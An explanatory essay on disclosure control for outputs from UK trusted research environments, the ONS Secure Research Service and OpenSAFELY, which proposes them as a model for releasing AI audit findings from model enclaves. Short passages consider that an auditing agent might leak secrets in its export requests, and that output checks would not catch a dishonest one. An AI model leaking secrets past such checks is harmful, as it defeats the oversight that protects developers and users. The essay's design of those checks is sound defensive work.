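# Output checking in trusted research environments as a model for releasing AI audit findings

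## Sealed data, released results and the Five Safes

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure computing service in which approved researchers analyse confidential data that they cannot take out. In Britain the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the tax authority, universities and medical charities run such services. Researchers work on data such as health records or company surveys inside the system and ask to take out only their results. Anything they ask to take out, whether a table, a chart, a passage of text, a log or a trained model, is an output. Before an output leaves, someone reviews whether it could reveal facts about a person or a firm. Practitioners call this review output checking. AI audits can pose a similar problem, because an investigator may need to see a developer's secrets to test a model and must then publish findings that do not reveal them.

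Research done in a TRE is of no use to anyone outside unless the results leave, but some results reveal a record they were drawn from. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. A researcher takes no records out and publishes only total company turnover by sector. One sector contains just two companies, with a joint turnover of £1,000,000. Company A knows that its own turnover was £400,000, so it can subtract that from the total and learn that its rival's was £600,000.

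### Five questions about access

British TREs commonly describe their controls using the Five Safes, a framework from the ONS that judges data access on five dimensions: projects, people, data, settings and outputs. Green and Ritchie (2023) recount in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* that the ONS board received a proposal at the start of 2003 for a virtual research data centre where academics could analyse sensitive records under controlled conditions. The proposal included a four-part framework, and "safe data" was added a few years later so that the framework could also describe data sets with some or all of the identifying detail removed. The first detailed description, *Five Safes* by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, did not appear until 2016.

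Under *safe projects*, the data owner asks whether this use of the data is appropriate, which usually means lawful, ethical and of some public benefit. The checks can range from none to expert review of a written justification. Desai and colleagues also raise cases they do not settle, including a project whose results would criticise the data owner.

*Safe people* concerns whether researchers will use the data properly. Desai and colleagues report that the great majority of past breaches in academic work were mistakes. The next most common cause was researchers ignoring a rule because it got in their way, without intending to identify anybody. Desai and colleagues therefore trust training more than the threat of prosecution, and they knew of no case in which a national statistical institute had prosecuted a researcher.

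*Safe settings* covers the place and technology used to access the data. Settings range from a supervised room to a file on the open internet. A remote log-in that shows researchers the data but keeps the files on the owner's servers falls between the two. *Safe data* concerns how easily somebody could recognise a person in the records once the names are gone. Removing detail lowers that risk but also limits what the research can find, so Desai and colleagues would adjust this control last. Under *safe outputs*, the owner asks whether the results would disclose anything confidential.

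Each of the five is a scale. An owner can turn one control down and another up, and can release the same data set by several routes, as a comparison by Green and Ritchie shows:

| Route | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
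| Controlled use, as in a TRE | High: application with human review | High: compulsory training | High: isolated environment | High: manual review of every output | Minimal: de-identification only |

Because so little is done to the data in a TRE, much depends on checking the outputs. Desai and colleagues describe safe outputs as covering the residual risk after the other four controls have been applied. A well-trained researcher with an approved project and a locked-down machine may still write, by mistake, that one named company accounts for most of a pattern. OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on the GP records of over 58 million people in England. The Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* takes the same view of safe outputs, noting that even aggregated results can identify patients.

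*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) makes the reason clearer by separating two flows of information. Data go from the owner to a few vetted people, and outputs then go to the public. Training and isolated machines restrain the vetted people but not the readers of the published table, who may include a neighbour, a journalist or company A.

### How a figure discloses a record

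The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) defines a disclosure as a person or organisation recognising or learning something from released data that they did not already know about another person or organisation. Statistical disclosure control (SDC) is the set of rules and methods that statisticians use to prevent this. According to the British guidance, no method removes the risk altogether while leaving the figures useful, so the aim is an acceptably low risk.

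Primary disclosure happens when a single output reveals a confidential fact by itself. The City of London has many offices and few residents, so a table of a rare cancer by local authority might show one case there. The patient and people who know the patient could recognise the entry. Secondary disclosure happens when someone works out a confidential fact by combining an output with other information. That information may be in the same table. If a statistician blanks out one small cell but leaves the row total, a reader can recover the missing number by subtraction, so the statistician has to blank out further cells as well. The boundary between the two types is not perfectly sharp, and company A's case already counts as secondary disclosure because the company needed its own accounts to find its rival's turnover.

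The most common defence is the threshold rule, which sets a minimum number of people or firms behind each released figure. The textbook minimum is three. If a company C joins the sector and the total rises to £1,200,000, company A can tell only that the other two share £800,000 between them. According to Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, three is also the only value with a clear statistical justification, yet most organisations now use five or ten to leave a margin for error and to guard against subtraction between outputs. Ritchie calls the choice an organisational preference. In some cases the law sets the minimum, as in the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, which requires at least five returns behind any statistic. A threshold gives little protection when one contributor is much larger than the others, so a dominance rule limits how much of a released total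 may come from its largest contributors. For tables of business values, the Government Analysis Function advises producers to keep the exact settings of these rules confidential, since a reader who knows them can undo part of the protection.

Differencing is secondary disclosure by subtracting one released figure from another. An invented example shows how it gets past a threshold. A researcher asks to release the number of patients in a region who have a certain diagnosis, which is 214. The service uses a threshold of ten, and the figure clears it easily. A month later another researcher, on a different project, asks to release the number of patients with that diagnosis in the region outside one town, which is 208. That clears the threshold too. Anyone who holds both publications can now compute

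214 − 208 = 6

and knows that six patients live in the town. Had either researcher asked to release the six directly, the checker would have refused.

Even a count of six can reveal private facts about the patients. Suppose both tables also give the number of these patients who have been treated for addiction, with 31 in the region and 25 outside the town. The difference is again six, so every patient with the diagnosis in the town has been treated for addiction. A neighbour who knew only about one patient's diagnosis now knows about the addiction as well. Output checkers call this a class disclosure because it reveals a fact about everyone in a group without singling anyone out.

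Averages leak in the same way. In Ritchie's example, mean earnings in a village of 16 people are £49,125. A researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and reports a mean of £32,400 for the remaining 15. Multiplying each mean by the number of people gives totals of £786,000 and £486,000, so the omitted villager earned £300,000.

In the case of the 214 patients, the checker could round both counts to the nearest ten. Each becomes 210, and a reader learns only that the town has between zero and nine patients. The checker could also refuse the later table, or require all researchers to use the same geographical areas, which the Government Analysis Function recommends to avoid the problem. Unless rounding or standard areas apply to every release, the checker has to know that the earlier figure exists, because a threshold tests each figure separately and the risk comes from comparing the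 two.

### A house of cards or a graphic equaliser

The main criticism of the Five Safes comes from Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*. They wrote in Australia while the federal government was drafting the framework into legislation. They object that the framework doesn't define how safe is safe enough, so an organisation can adopt it and declare its data safe without any protection against re-identification. They also object that it gives no reason to prefer methods with a mathematical guarantee, chiefly differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to results so that no single person's record can change them by much.

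They also dispute the idea that strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another. Supporters compare the framework to a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a sound system, but Culnane and colleagues compare it to a house of cards. If the people turn out to be untrustworthy, the project description is worthless, because they wrote it, and a remote system no longer protects the data, because a determined user can record the screen. Culnane and colleagues also object that the owner assesses the risk at a single point in time, although new data sets that someone could link to the release keep appearing. The example of the 214 patients supports this objection, because the regional count was safe until the second table came out.

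Green and Ritchie reply that this is a straw man, since the critics treat "safe" as an absolute standard and the framework treats it as a scale. This reply is weaker than it seems, because Culnane and colleagues themselves describe safety as a position on a continuum, and part of their complaint is that nobody has marked points along it. The two sides are closer than their metaphors suggest on how the dimensions depend on each other. Green and Ritchie accept that the chance of a researcher's mistake depends on the computer system and that the system's effectiveness depends on training. They conclude that an owner should think about each dimension separately and then judge them all together.

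Green and Ritchie's better argument is that the public benefit of a project and the strength of a password system have no common unit, so any formula that trades one against the other relies on an arbitrary exchange rate. Even the most technical estimates, those for the chance of re-identification in a given data set, depend on what the modeller assumes about the attacker's motive, time, prior knowledge and access to other releases. Green and Ritchie regard such figures as useful for comparing one protection with another but spurious as a measure of real risk. They count the framework's lack of numbers as a strength, because it makes decision-makers collect evidence and argue about it. Ritchie devised the framework, so he is defending his own design. He and Green concede that using it guarantees nothing, and they call one government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless.

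Bailie and Gong, who are sympathetic to the Five Safes, concede to critics that the framework has no yardsticks and gives no watertight guarantee. They add that differential privacy, though rigorous, addresses only certain aspects of the data and outputs, not whether a project is worth doing or a researcher is honest. The Five Safes seem useful as a list of what to consider, but they are a poor way to decide whether a particular table may be released. For that decision, a TRE needs the rules of SDC and someone to apply them, often through principles-based checking, in which a trained checker may release an output that breaks a rule of thumb or withhold one that satisfies it.

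### An AI model in place of the records

A model enclave is a sealed computing environment where others can test a developer's AI model without copying it. It is to the model roughly what a TRE is to patient records. An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates another model by choosing its own tests and reporting its findings. Each finding is a claim about the audited model together with the evidence offered for it. An agent might claim that a model gives worse medical advice to users who write in broken English, and attach fifty conversations as evidence. To get this finding out of the enclave, the agent or its operators would make an export request. Which of the rules developed for TREs could then be used to decide what leaves?

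An AI audit involves several kinds of material that a release must not reveal. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, are the most valuable because anyone who obtains them can run the model outside the developer's control. The architecture, the design those numbers fit into, may be a trade secret. Logs and conversations can contain user data, such as someone's medical question. A test of whether the model will help build a weapon can yield hazardous instructions, which remain hazardous when an auditor quotes them as evidence. Secret test questions lose their value once published, since later models may train on them and pass without the ability the test was meant to measure. Of these, only user data closely resembles what statisticians designed statistical disclosure control (SDC) to protect.

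The agent also fits the framework awkwardly. Green and Ritchie mention a live debate over whether AI systems belong under people, settings or outputs. An auditing agent could arguably go under any of the three, because it is the investigator, a piece of software inside the enclave and the writer of the report. The choice matters because output checking assumes the researcher is honest. In Ritchie's guide, the checker looks for mistakes and poor statistics and does not try to catch a researcher who falsifies results to smuggle data out. A checker probably could not detect that, and the safe people dimension should have kept such a researcher away from the data. Whoever runs a model enclave would need either grounds for trusting an agent to the same degree or a stricter check on what leaves the enclave.

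Project approval is already difficult in TREs when researchers cannot specify the data they need before they start. Humpherson, writing as head of regulation at the UK's statistics regulator, describes in *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model* a researcher who wants to link wealth to health but does not know which variables will matter. The researcher must apply again when the first choice proves wrong. Humpherson tentatively suggests approving broad areas of research, or "safe programmes", instead of narrow projects. An agent that chooses each test based on the previous one would face this problem constantly.

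Bailie and Gong also point out that a Five Safes assessment is a self-assessment by the body that holds the data. For a model enclave, that body could well be the developer, and the finding under review could describe the developer's own failures. Desai and colleagues listed research that criticises the data owner among the harder cases for project approval, but such criticism would be routine in an AI audit.

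## The ONS Secure Research Service and checking by judgement

The Secure Research Service (SRS) is the ONS's TRE for outside researchers. The ONS counted 868 active projects there in July 2026, and researchers had started 254 projects over the previous year. SRS staff check outputs against numerical rules such as the threshold, but they can set a rule aside when it gives the wrong answer for a particular output. An AI audit may need the same flexibility, because much of what an auditing agent reports will not be a table of counts.

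### From application to release

Researchers need accreditation before seeing any data. The ONS asks for a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics content, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. Applicants must also pass the Safe Researcher Training assessment and accept a declaration committing them to protect confidentiality. Full accreditation lasts five years. Someone who does not yet qualify can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited colleague at the same organisation supervises the work and accepts responsibility for any breach.

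The project also needs approval, which the ONS says takes about ten weeks. Reviewers assess whether the project is feasible and ethical, and some data owners decide for themselves whether to allow it. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, then accredits the project on behalf of a Research Accreditation Panel. The researcher can open the data only after this. Depending on the data set and the researcher's employer, the researcher may work in a secure room, at the office or at home, but never outside the UK.

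Suppose a researcher is studying whether pupils who often change school do worse in exams. She makes a table of pupils by region and number of moves, and wants to take it out of the Secure Research Service. She first applies disclosure control herself, then fills in an output request form listing the data sets behind the table. By the start of 2022, a small but growing share of data sets had their own disclosure rules, so the ONS (2022) gave researchers a spreadsheet showing each data set's threshold and any extra rules.

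ONS staff then check the table for confidentiality problems and make sure it fits the project's aims, according to *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024) by ADR UK, a partnership that supports research on government records. In early 2022 the team allowed five working days for this, and the count restarted whenever a researcher answered a query. The ONS later reported average clearance times closer to 15 working days. ONS policy also requires staff to log every release, and the ONS expects the log to include the data involved, the recipient, the disclosure control decisions and the reasons for them.

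### One clearance level instead of three

Until June 2024 the SRS had three levels of clearance for different uses of an output, with stricter requirements for broader uses. The levels were probably pre-publication clearance, publication clearance and code files, which have separate headings on an older ONS page. The ONS replaced the three levels with a single one called SRS Output Clearance. Researchers may keep a cleared output indefinitely, and may share or use it freely within the project's permissions and agreed scope. They do not need a second check before publishing it.

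ADR UK gave two reasons for the change. Researchers were requesting more outputs, and more complicated ones, and the ONS wanted a settled process before moving projects to a new platform, the Integrated Data Service. The second reason no longer applies, because the ONS has since announced in *Important update on the Future of the Secure Research Service (SRS)* that it will keep running the SRS indefinitely.

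*Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for organisations that run TREs, gives a better argument for a single level. Two-stage clearance made sense when researchers had to travel to a secure room, because a quick first check let them take early results away and work on them elsewhere. Most researchers respected the arrangement, although some regularly presented results in public before the final check. Remote access then removed much of the need for early release, and TREs had made the first check so thorough that they were in effect doing the same work twice.

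A service that checks outputs only once relies more heavily on that one decision. Green and colleagues would let a two-stage service skip the search for differencing at the first stage, but a one-stage service has no later chance to catch it. According to the ONS, accredited researchers must make their research outputs openly available, so SRS staff have to treat a cleared table as something anyone may eventually read.

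### Why the threshold is ten

By default, SRS staff check every output against a minimum count of ten. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), which covers the department's data in the SRS, justifies the number as high enough to protect a range of data sets and easy for staff to check. Data owners can ask for a higher or lower number.

The choice of ten was less scientific than this suggests. Ritchie (2021), in *Ten is the safest number that there's ever been*, traces it to 2003, when the ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory, a research facility, raised its threshold from three to ten. Its staff had run simulations on random data and found that the chance of disclosure by differencing became negligible once the threshold passed five or six. They also thought ten would deal with cases where several records came from the same business. The simulations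 are now lost. According to Ritchie, a main reason for choosing ten in particular was that it seemed high enough to avoid questions about differencing and researchers would accept it.

Other facilities then adopted the threshold of ten, and Ritchie knows of no justification for it beyond its popularity. He found secure facilities in the UK public sector using thresholds from three to thirty. He also describes training courses where trainers tried to defend ten on statistical grounds and always lost the argument.

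No threshold can rule out differencing, since for any table there is another that differs from it by one person. To prove a table safe, a checker would have to know every past and future table made from the same data. Ritchie therefore distinguishes two policies. Under "strong differencing", an organisation chooses its thresholds and comparisons so that nobody has a reasonable chance of subtracting one published table from another. Under "weak differencing", it weighs the chance of a harmful subtraction against the loss of useful tables. Official statisticians can attempt the strong policy because they plan their tables in advance. A research service cannot easily do so because researchers decide what to tabulate as they go. An auditing agent that chooses its own tests would present the same difficulty.

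Ritchie also argues that a higher threshold can make matters worse. In one of his examples, a table shows 40 residents aged 60 to 64. A second table divides the same people by education. Four of them have degrees, so under a threshold of five the researcher hides that number and lowers the row total to 36, which stops anyone recovering it from within the table. But anyone who has both tables can compute

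40 − 36 = 4.

With a threshold of three, the count of four would have been shown openly, leaving nothing to recover. I would not conclude that a threshold of three protects people better, since readers learn the same number either way. But the example shows that hiding a count in one table may achieve nothing if another table reveals it. The Department for Education requires researchers to adjust totals as in this example, so the weakness matters in practice for the SRS.

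In a second example, a table reports that 92% of the 12 rural residents aged 50 to 54 are white, which means 11 are white and one is not. A checker who only compared the 12 with the threshold of ten would release the table. Ritchie suggests that researchers should always show the smaller of the two percentages, which would make the problem easier to notice.

### When one firm dominates the total

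A threshold on the number of contributors takes no account of their size. In an invented sector, three firms have turnovers of 80, 15 and 5, and the published total is 100. The second firm can subtract its own 15 to learn that the largest firm's turnover is at most 85, which is only 6.25% above the true figure. The smallest firm can do the same but gets 95, which is 18.75% too high.

A dominance rule can take the form of a protection percentage. Under a 10% rule, no contributor should be able to estimate another's figure to within 10%. The second-largest firm can make the closest estimate of the largest, so the checker needs to test only that pair. The figure fails if

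total − largest − second largest < 10% of the largest.

In this example the left side is 5 and the right side is 8, so the checker should not release the total. The small firms' turnover provides the protection, because the second firm cannot separate it from its rival's. Adding more small firms does not help unless they add turnover. If eight firms shared the last 5, the total would cover ten firms and pass the SRS's default threshold, but the second firm could estimate its rival's turnover just as closely.

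The guidance for SRS researchers gives no such percentage. The training course slides, Safe Researcher Training's *Statistical disclosure control* (2025), describe dominance as a problem to look out for. They include a table of average incomes in two invented villages, where 22 graduates in one village have a mean income of £98,836. A single very rich graduate could be pulling up that average, but a reader cannot tell from the table alone. The trainers advise researchers to know their data and to rely mainly on large numbers of observations. This is a sensible habit, but the example of the ten firms shows that it does not guarantee a safe output.

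The Department for Education does not set a dominance rule either, perhaps because most of its policy concerns counts of people. Green and colleagues report that when data providers leave out a standard rule, it is typically this one. Providers of business data may omit it deliberately, because official advice is to keep the settings of such rules confidential. The omission still leaves a good deal to the checker's judgement.

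### Rules, principles and exceptions

Under rules-based checking, staff apply fixed limits and release any output that meets them. UK LLC, a TRE for data from long-running population studies, comes close to this. According to its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, reviewers reject any request that contains a count below ten, including zero.

A fixed rule about zeros in tables can miss whether a particular zero discloses anything. Safe Researcher Training asks researchers which of several statements would be disclosive, including that no one in Shetland earns over £50,000 a year and that no one there earns over £500 million. Both correspond to an empty cell in a table. The first, if true, would reveal an upper limit on every islander's income, while the second would tell readers nothing they had not already assumed. Another slide shows a table of young people's qualifications with a harmless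 zero for 16- and 17-year-olds with degrees. A fixed rule would either block all three outputs or release them all, so somebody has to consider what each zero means.

One advantage of fixed rules, according to the online guide *Quantitative Data*, is consistency across time, data sources and teams. Another is that researchers can see in advance what will pass. Fixed rules therefore suit official statistics, where the same tables are produced repeatedly, and services where researchers submit their analysis remotely as a job for the computer to run.

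Green and colleagues doubt that fixed rules save money by reducing the need for staff expertise and negotiation. They report that all rules-based services allow informal exceptions, so they still need trained staff, and researchers may be treated unequally because nobody has stated the grounds for an exception. Principles-based checking makes those exceptions explicit. Nearly all the major secure environments for social science and public health in the UK use it, including the SRS.

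In a principles-based service, a researcher may ask to release an output that breaks a rule of thumb if the output is not disclosive, it is important to the research, and the request is exceptional. The researcher must justify the request, and the checker makes the final decision. In December 2022, the ONS (2022) told SRS users that its rules had not changed but that a new form would require more justification for any exception.

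Judgement may vary. A checker may make mistakes or favour certain researchers, and having a check may make everyone overconfident. Green and colleagues answer that there is little evidence of these problems and that better training would remedy them. They also warn that checkers may have an incentive to refuse too much, and admit that this is difficult to monitor. The lack of evidence may therefore mean only that few people have looked. The ONS's log of decisions and reasons would be a good place to start looking.

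Many requests don't need an exception because the researcher can redesign the output. One table on the training slides divides 150 people by highest qualification and income quartile, and the minimum count is three. Hiding every smaller count would remove seven of the 20 cells. If the researcher instead combines people with postgraduate and undergraduate degrees, counts of 1 and 2 in the lowest income group become 3, and counts of 1 and 6 in the next group become 7. The trainers recommend redesigning a table over hiding cells, although four cells in this one would still be empty and someone would have to decide whether they reveal anything.

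### Extra rules from the data owner

Sometimes the owner of the data has the final say, rather than the checker. Suppose the table of pupils who change school includes a group of seven in one region. Because the count is below ten and the data belong to the Department for Education, the researcher has to ask the department for an exception. She must explain how she can reassure the public that the number identifies nobody, even in combination with published statistics, and why it is essential to her research. ONS staff retain some discretion, for instance over whether an empty cell is harmless, but the department decides whether to waive its own limits on counts.

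Those limits vary with the data, as the Department for Education sets out:

| Data | Small counts | Examples of other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Most data on pupils, learners and teachers | No counts from 1 to 9; zero normally allowed | Totals must equal the sum of the figures left after suppression |
| Children in need or in local authority care | The letter "c" replaces counts from 1 to 5 | National and regional figures to the nearest 10; no figures for individual schools |
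| Data linked to higher education records | All counts to the nearest 5, so 1 and 2 become 0 | No averages from seven or fewer people |

When an output combines several sources, the strictest applicable rules govern it. The rules for children in need or in care are clearly tougher in some respects, as one would expect for such sensitive records. The rules for higher education data are harder to rank. The SRS could release a count of seven students rounded to five, which hides the exact number but shows that the group is small. It could not release a count of seven school pupils without an exception.

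Some of the department's restrictions have little to do with preventing people from being identified. The department publicly promised not to hold schools to account for exam results from the summers of 2020 and 2021, during the Covid pandemic. It therefore forbids researchers from publishing those results for individual schools, however many pupils each figure covers. One can defend this rule as keeping a promise, but it also shows that a data owner can use output rules to prevent unwelcome comparisons between institutions. That power would be much more troubling if the owner were an AI developer and the comparison concerned the safety of its models.

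The department also has some control after clearance. For most of its data, researchers must notify it before they publish, and they need its consent unless the project agreement already permits publication. Researchers have more protection when they use a data set that links school records with Ministry of Justice records. Both departments must see public outputs at least ten working days before release, but researchers may publish all their findings without interference, as long as they comply with the agreement and the departments' legal duties. The departments can therefore check for a breach without being able to veto the conclusions.

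### Leaving quality to the researcher

Green and colleagues advise checkers to judge disclosure risk, not statistical quality, unless poor quality creates a confidentiality problem. A checker may mention an error, but the researcher decides what to publish. Some people who work in TREs disagree, arguing that careless statistics may be a sign of carelessness with data and that junior researchers benefit from checkers' help. Green and colleagues counter with anecdotal evidence that researchers take less care when they expect the TRE to find their mistakes.

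Another reason to keep disclosure checks separate from quality review is that government departments can be sensitive about results and about comments on their own activities, as Green and colleagues note. If a department could refuse an output for poor quality, it could hold back an embarrassing result without claiming that the result disclosed anything. Green and colleagues therefore want any outside reviewer to state exactly what it is checking for and whether it can refuse an output or only advise. They also recommend that TREs check statistics, not whole papers, partly because someone reading a full paper can more easily confuse a disclosure check with a review of the argument.

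The separation is incomplete because good statistics are often also safe. Safe Researcher Training points out that tiny groups, extreme outliers and very skewed data are bad for both quality and confidentiality. A checker who asks a researcher to merge groups of two or three people does so to protect confidentiality, though the change may also improve the analysis.

SRS staff check whether each output fits the approved project, and Green and colleagues are also sceptical of this check. They had evidence of only two outputs outside a project's scope, both in subject areas obviously different from the project's. In a study of low pay, for example, a checker could hardly object to figures on housing, commuting or training. They would still ask researchers to confirm that each output is in scope, because the question may make some of them stop and think, but they would not have staff verify every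 answer.

### Mistakes and sanctions

Green and colleagues see good evidence for assuming that researchers are honest, even when arguing for an exception. They are less confident that researchers will avoid mistakes or follow good practice. If a researcher repeatedly submits poor outputs, they suggest first giving those outputs slower, special handling, then refusing access until the researcher complies or retrains.

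Security breaches can bring heavier penalties. The ONS warns that accessing the SRS incorrectly may lead to suspension and further sanctions. The ONS's consultation document *Digital Economy Act 2017* explains that the UK Statistics Authority can withdraw accreditation, and that unlawfully disclosing personal information received for research can be a criminal offence.

In early 2022 the ONS reminded researchers working from home to connect through their employer's secure network, after a small number had used their own home connection directly, some by accident and some deliberately. It added that it rarely imposed sanctions for a genuine error if the researcher reported it before the investigations team found it. This leniency gives researchers a reason to report mistakes early, while there may still be time to limit the damage.

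## OpenSAFELY and its two-checker rule

OpenSAFELY, the platform for research on English GP records, shows researchers only their results, whereas the SRS lets them open the records they study. Researchers write code, the platform runs it on the records, and two trained people check whatever the researchers want to take out. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs the platform, and NHS England is legally responsible for the service. An auditing agent could work similarly, submitting tests to run on a model without handling the model itself.

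### Analysing records without seeing them

The records stay in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, two companies that supply software to GP surgeries. The companies replace names and other direct identifiers with codes, but the Bennett Institute doesn't consider this enough protection. Its *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) reports that most people in the United States probably have a unique combination of postcode, gender and date of birth. The dates of medical events make a patient's record even more distinctive.

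According to the Bennett Institute, a researcher who wants to study, for example, hospital admissions among people with cancer starts with dummy data, which are random records that OpenSAFELY generates for testing code. Once her code works on her own computer, she submits it as a job. The platform runs the job on the real records and adds it to a public log showing who requested it and what it does. She must publish the code when she publishes her results or within 12 months of running it, whichever comes first.

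When the job finishes, she views her tables and charts in Airlock, a web application inside the secure environment. She has run her code without being able to browse patients' histories, but the results may still reveal something confidential, such as a count of two patients, because nobody has checked them yet. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* therefore forbids her to describe unreleased results aloud, copy them onto paper, share her screen or let a colleague look over her shoulder.

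### From request to release

The researcher applies disclosure control herself and then chooses the files she needs. For each group of files, she explains what the variables mean, how many patients the figures cover, which other tables someone could combine with them, and which controls she has used.

An OpenSAFELY request form includes a worked example about a table of monthly hospital admissions of people with cancer, by ethnicity, from March to July 2020. In the example, the researcher identifies the table as the data behind a particular chart and reports having removed small monthly counts. Researchers must not quote any figures from their results on the form, presumably because they email it before anyone has checked it. An auditing agent could leak secrets in the same way when it explains why it is asking to release a finding.

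Two checkers then review every file independently. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* gives them three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The output meets the disclosure requirements | A checker can release it |
| Approve subject to change | The type of output is acceptable, but a disclosure problem remains | The researcher fixes the problem and submits the file again |
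| Reject | OpenSAFELY does not release this type of output, such as results for individual GP practices | The file stays inside |

OpenSAFELY's *Review a request* describes the simpler choice checkers now make for each file in Airlock. They either approve the file or request changes, which requires a comment. Each checker completes a review before the two compare decisions. If they disagree about a file, they discuss it until they agree. In rare cases, they reject a whole request because it contains data that must not be released.

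The earlier instructions in OpenSAFELY's *Reviewing the release request* let a third checker break a deadlock. If the researcher could not satisfy the checker who objected to a file, the third checker could give the second approval, so the file could be released on a two-to-one vote. Requiring agreement seems safer because a published table cannot be withdrawn, although it lets one stubborn checker hold up a harmless output.

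Airlock enforces some of these rules itself. It requires two reviews before release and, according to OpenSAFELY's *About Airlock*, prevents checkers from reviewing their own requests. This matters because the checkers are also researchers who use the platform. Once both checkers have approved all the files, one of them releases them to the jobs site, a server outside the secure environment, where the researcher's collaborators can view them.

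### How checkers train

OpenSAFELY users need accreditation through Safe Researcher Training, the same course that SRS users take. The Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* describes that course's examples as too simple to prepare someone to check complex health research. Checkers therefore take a further course, which Ritchie and colleagues at the University of the West of England developed for the ONS. OpenSAFELY staff added examples from their own platform. The further course also covers how to deal with a researcher who is unhappy about a refusal. After the course, candidates must pass an assessment before they can check real outputs. They assess sample requests and answer an essay-style question.

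A second checker helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each missed one problem in ten, independently of the other, both would miss only one in a hundred. OpenSAFELY's checkers take the same course, read the same description from the researcher and have no direct access to the patient records. They probably miss some of the same problems, so a second review is likely to help less than this calculation suggests.

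### Removing small counts and rounding the rest

OpenSAFELY used to require researchers to remove any count of 5 or fewer. When they also rounded the remaining counts to the nearest 5, a published 5 unintentionally revealed that the true count was 6 or 7, because counts from 3 to 7 round to 5 and the researchers had already removed 3, 4 and 5. A published 10 revealed less, because the true count could be anything from 8 to 12.

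Under the current rule in OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*, researchers remove counts of 7 or fewer before rounding:

| True count | Published under the old rule | Published under the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Removed | Removed |
| 6 or 7 | 5 | Removed |
| 8 to 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 to 17 | 15 | 15 |

Under the old threshold, a published 5 stood for a true count of 6 or 7, both large enough to release. These counts had less protection against subtraction than larger ones, but now every rounded count could stand for any of five true values. Researchers can usually leave a zero in place, unless it reveals something about everyone in a group.

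Another of OpenSAFELY's examples shows how the rule affects a whole table:

| Age | Heart disease: true count | Heart disease: published | Population: true count | Population: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 3 | Removed | 18 | 20 |
| 31–40 | 8 | 10 | 23 | 25 |
| 41–50 | 16 | 15 | 31 | 30 |
| 51+ | 23 | 25 | 44 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 116 | 120 |

The researcher calculates each total from the published figures, so that nobody can recover the missing 3 by subtraction. The population total is therefore 120, although 116 on its own would round to 115. The heart disease total happens to be 50 both before and after rounding.

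At first OpenSAFELY recommended rounding only when staff saw a risk of differencing, for instance when a researcher ran the same analysis at two dates. It now asks researchers to round every count. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* attributes the change to the growing number of projects. Researchers were studying overlapping groups of patients, which made risky pairs of tables harder to spot.

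Some risk remains even after rounding. If a count in a monthly report moves from 10 to 15, the true increase could be anything from one to nine. Someone who knows from another source that the count rose by one can work out that it went from 12 to 13. OpenSAFELY also warns that adding one diagnosis code to an earlier study may bring in seven or fewer extra patients. The researcher may then have to wait until enough patients have changed practices before running the study again.

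According to OpenSAFELY, rounding makes little difference to most results because its populations are so large. It would matter more for an AI audit based on 50 conversations. A model that failed in 12 of them would appear to have failed in 10, and one that failed in 13 would appear to have failed in 15.

Removing counts causes a different problem for survival curves, which show how many patients remain free of an event over time. Calculating these curves requires a number at each step, and zero must be distinguishable from a small count. OpenSAFELY therefore recommends "midpoint 6" rounding, which turns counts from 1 to 6 into 3, counts from 7 to 12 into 9, and so on, while zero stays zero. Researchers label the rounded columns so that checkers don't mistake a 3 for a true count of three patients.

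OpenSAFELY calls this method unbiased, but it is slightly biased. A published 3 stands for a true count from 1 to 6. If all six are equally likely, they average 3.5, so the published number is half a patient too low on average. The method is also inconsistent with the current threshold, because a published 9 can stand for a true count of 7, which the main rule would remove. This is probably harmless, since each published number covers six possible counts. OpenSAFELY's explanation of the method still refers to the old threshold of 5.

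The Bennett Institute describes its checking as principles-based, but these rules leave checkers with less discretion than that term suggests. OpenSAFELY made the rules conservative to reduce the need for judgement. Researchers can ask for exceptions on much the same grounds as at the SRS, but OpenSAFELY says it will not tolerate repeated requests.

### How long the checks take

The most detailed figures come from the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service*. Researchers made 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. The monthly number rose from fewer than ten in 2021 to more than 40 by late 2022. The median request contained five files, and three quarters contained fewer than 13. Across 84 projects, the median number of requests was two, although many were still running and could make more.

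Checkers answered 91% of requests within seven days and 49% within two. These figures measure the time to a reply, which could be a request for changes. A researcher who had to correct and resubmit a table would have waited longer for its release.

Between August and October 2022, reviewers also recorded how long they spent on 75 requests. About 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than 30. The few that took 30 to 40 minutes accounted for just over 30% of all reviewing time.

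For a request with five files, ten minutes allows two minutes per file. In that time, a trained checker can probably confirm that a table has no small or unrounded counts, but would struggle to search earlier releases for a table that someone could subtract from it. With so little time, the decision to round all counts makes more sense, because rounding reduces the need for such a search.

Later figures are less precise. In February 2025, the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* reported that checkers had handled most requests in under seven days and that most checks took under 30 minutes, but it did not give the number of requests. OpenSAFELY now aims to reply within five working days. The 2022 figures may be a poor guide to the current workload because the platform has since opened to studies unrelated to Covid, as announced in OpenSAFELY's *Platform news*.

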